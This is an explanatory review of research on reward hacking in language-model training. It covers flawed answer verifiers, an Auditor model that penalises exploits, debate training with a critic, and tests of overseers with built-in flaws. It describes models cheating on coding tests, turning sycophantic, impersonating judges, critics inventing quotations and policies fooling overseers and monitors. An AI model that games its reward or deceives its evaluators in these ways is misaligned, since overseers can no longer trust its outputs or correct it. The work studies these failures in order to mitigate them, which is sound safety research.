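Ray added the checks one at a time. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the arithmetic checker's false-positive rate from 83.3% to 23.3%, and then comparing numbers more strictly cut it to zero. Ray also tested math-verify, an existing open-source checker, which accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray had classed as wrong. All 10 mentioned the right number but didn't present it properly as the final answer. Whether accepting them counts as an error depends on how strict the task is about format.

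In Ray's experiment, a simple learning algorithm that chose among ready-made arithmetic answers earned 97% of the available reward, though only 17% of its choices were correct. The ready-made answers already included exploits, and Ray did not train a language model on the flawed or repaired verifiers, so the result does not show how readily a language model would find exploits. The strict verifiers' perfect scores apply only to the cases that Ray generated.

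In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model, the Hacker, to search for exploits and another, the Auditor, to recognize them. The Hacker is a policy that tries to get high scores from a fixed reward model. The Auditor is a small network that uses the reward model's internal activity to estimate the probability that an output is genuinely good. The Hacker gets a higher reward when the Auditor rates its exploits as good, and the Auditor keeps training on the exploits it missed.

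The researchers then froze the Auditor and used it to train an ordinary policy with the reward

reward model's score × (Auditor's estimate)^γ

Setting γ to 2 or 3 worked best. With γ = 2, an output that the Auditor considers 20% likely to be genuine keeps only 4% of its score.

They tested the method on sycophancy, excessive length and cheating on coding tests. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

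| Measure | Before RLHF | Ordinary RLHF | With a stronger KL penalty | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 36.4% |
| Average length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 261 | 157 |
| Programs that cheat on tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 18.4% |
| Programming problems solved | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% | 38.4% |

The Auditor reduced all three kinds of exploitation without making the model worse at programming. It was less effective against exploits unlike those it had trained on. In a separate comparison, the model cheated on 61.3% of coding tasks after ordinary training. An Auditor trained on coding reduced this to 19.6%, but one trained only on sycophancy reduced it to 48.2%. The researchers warn that the method may miss failures caused by mistakes in the human preference data. If people consistently prefer a certain kind of false answer, the Auditor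 may learn to treat it as genuine.

### Giving the evaluator a critic

During debate training, a critic examines every output, so no error is missed just because the output containing it wasn't sampled for review. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested the method at Google DeepMind on competition-style maths problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge gives the reward.

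A single policy, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted as the solver, writing a solution, and also as the critic, writing a short critique of that solution under a different prompt. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the share against. The judge never saw the correct answer and did not change during training.

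In the comparison training, there was no critic and the judge saw only the solution. The judge's approval kept rising, but the solver's accuracy peaked early and then fell. The solver learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

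With a critic, the solver did not develop this habit, and the judge's verdicts matched the true answers about as well for much longer.

| Training reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because, on tasks without known answers, a developer cannot tell when accuracy starts to fall and so cannot stop training at the best point.

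The two-point improvement is less certain than it looks because it comes from only three runs without a critic and four with one, and the statistical analysis treated several answers to the same question as independent. The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch training the solver. Slower learning may have delayed some hacking, but it would not by itself explain the higher peak.

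Debate also gave the policy a new way to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote long critiques and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to this unless developers restrict the players. They limited critiques to 50 to 150 words, but such a limit may stop the critic from explaining a subtle mistake. When they weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply recovered most of the lost accuracy.

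The researchers caution that debate may work less well on questions without a clear right answer, where a judge may find it harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one. In a blog post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in training prevents it. They expect people to design the rules of the debate and audit its results while AI judges evaluate individual outputs.

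The experiment also suggests how a few mistakes could have wide effects. Rewards from the AI judge carried over to new problems better than rewards for correct answers did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that one trick may fool a judge on any question, while a mathematical skill helps only with certain problems. A small number of prompts that reward the trick might therefore teach a model to use it widely. They did not test this by varying the number of exploitable prompts.

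### When the checker has the same blind spot

More audits will not find an error that the auditor cannot recognize. The sorting program that deletes repeated numbers will still pass a larger test suite if none of the new tests contain repeated numbers. An auditor that recognizes only a tenth of the evaluator's mistakes finds about as many in 1,000 audits as a perfect auditor would in 100.

Penalizing only the errors that an auditor recognizes can leave the others in place. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), researchers built six simple tasks in which a monitor could detect some versions of a hack but not others. Penalizing the hacks it detected did not suppress the versions it missed. They had adjusted the tasks to produce this failure, so the result shows that it can happen but not how often it happens.

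*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) examined which of an overseer's flaws can be repaired with AI assistance. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B to give clues in a simplified version of the word game Codenames. A fixed program guessed words in order of their similarity to the clue and stopped when it reached a bad word. The true score was the number of good words guessed before that.

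A simulated overseer estimated this score and supplied the reward. The researchers gave it one of three flaws:

- A lazy overseer ignored two of the six good words, so it sometimes scored a clue too low.
- A negligent overseer ignored two of the four bad words, so it sometimes scored a clue too high.
- A biased overseer considered all the words but underestimated how similar two of the bad ones were to the clue.

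They also tried two kinds of assistance. In one, the model listed the good words its clue was meant to suggest, and the overseer checked only those. This made up for the overseer's laziness. In the other, a second model also pointed out bad words the guesser might choose first, which made up for negligence as well. Neither made up for bias, because the overseer still had to compare the words and got the comparison wrong.

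In some runs, the researchers gave the model extra reward for fooling the overseer, to see whether the assistance would still work.

| Overseer | True score, ordinary reward | True score, extra reward for fooling |
|---|---|---|
| No flaw, no assistance | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Negligent, no assistance | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| Negligent, with critiques | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| Biased, no assistance | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| Biased, with critiques | 2.60 | 2.40 |

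Critiques almost eliminated the damage from the extra incentive under a negligent overseer and limited it under a biased one. But with the extra incentive, the biased overseer judged 65% of clues correctly, compared with 91% for the negligent overseer.

Critiques may be less safe in other settings than they look in this game. A reader commented on the post that the strongest critique in this game always names the bad word that limits the score, so a critic cannot win with a misleading objection the way DeepMind's critic did. One of the researchers replied that a biased overseer could still overrate a critique. They suggest combining overseers with different biases might help, but they expect biases that most people share to be much harder to correct.
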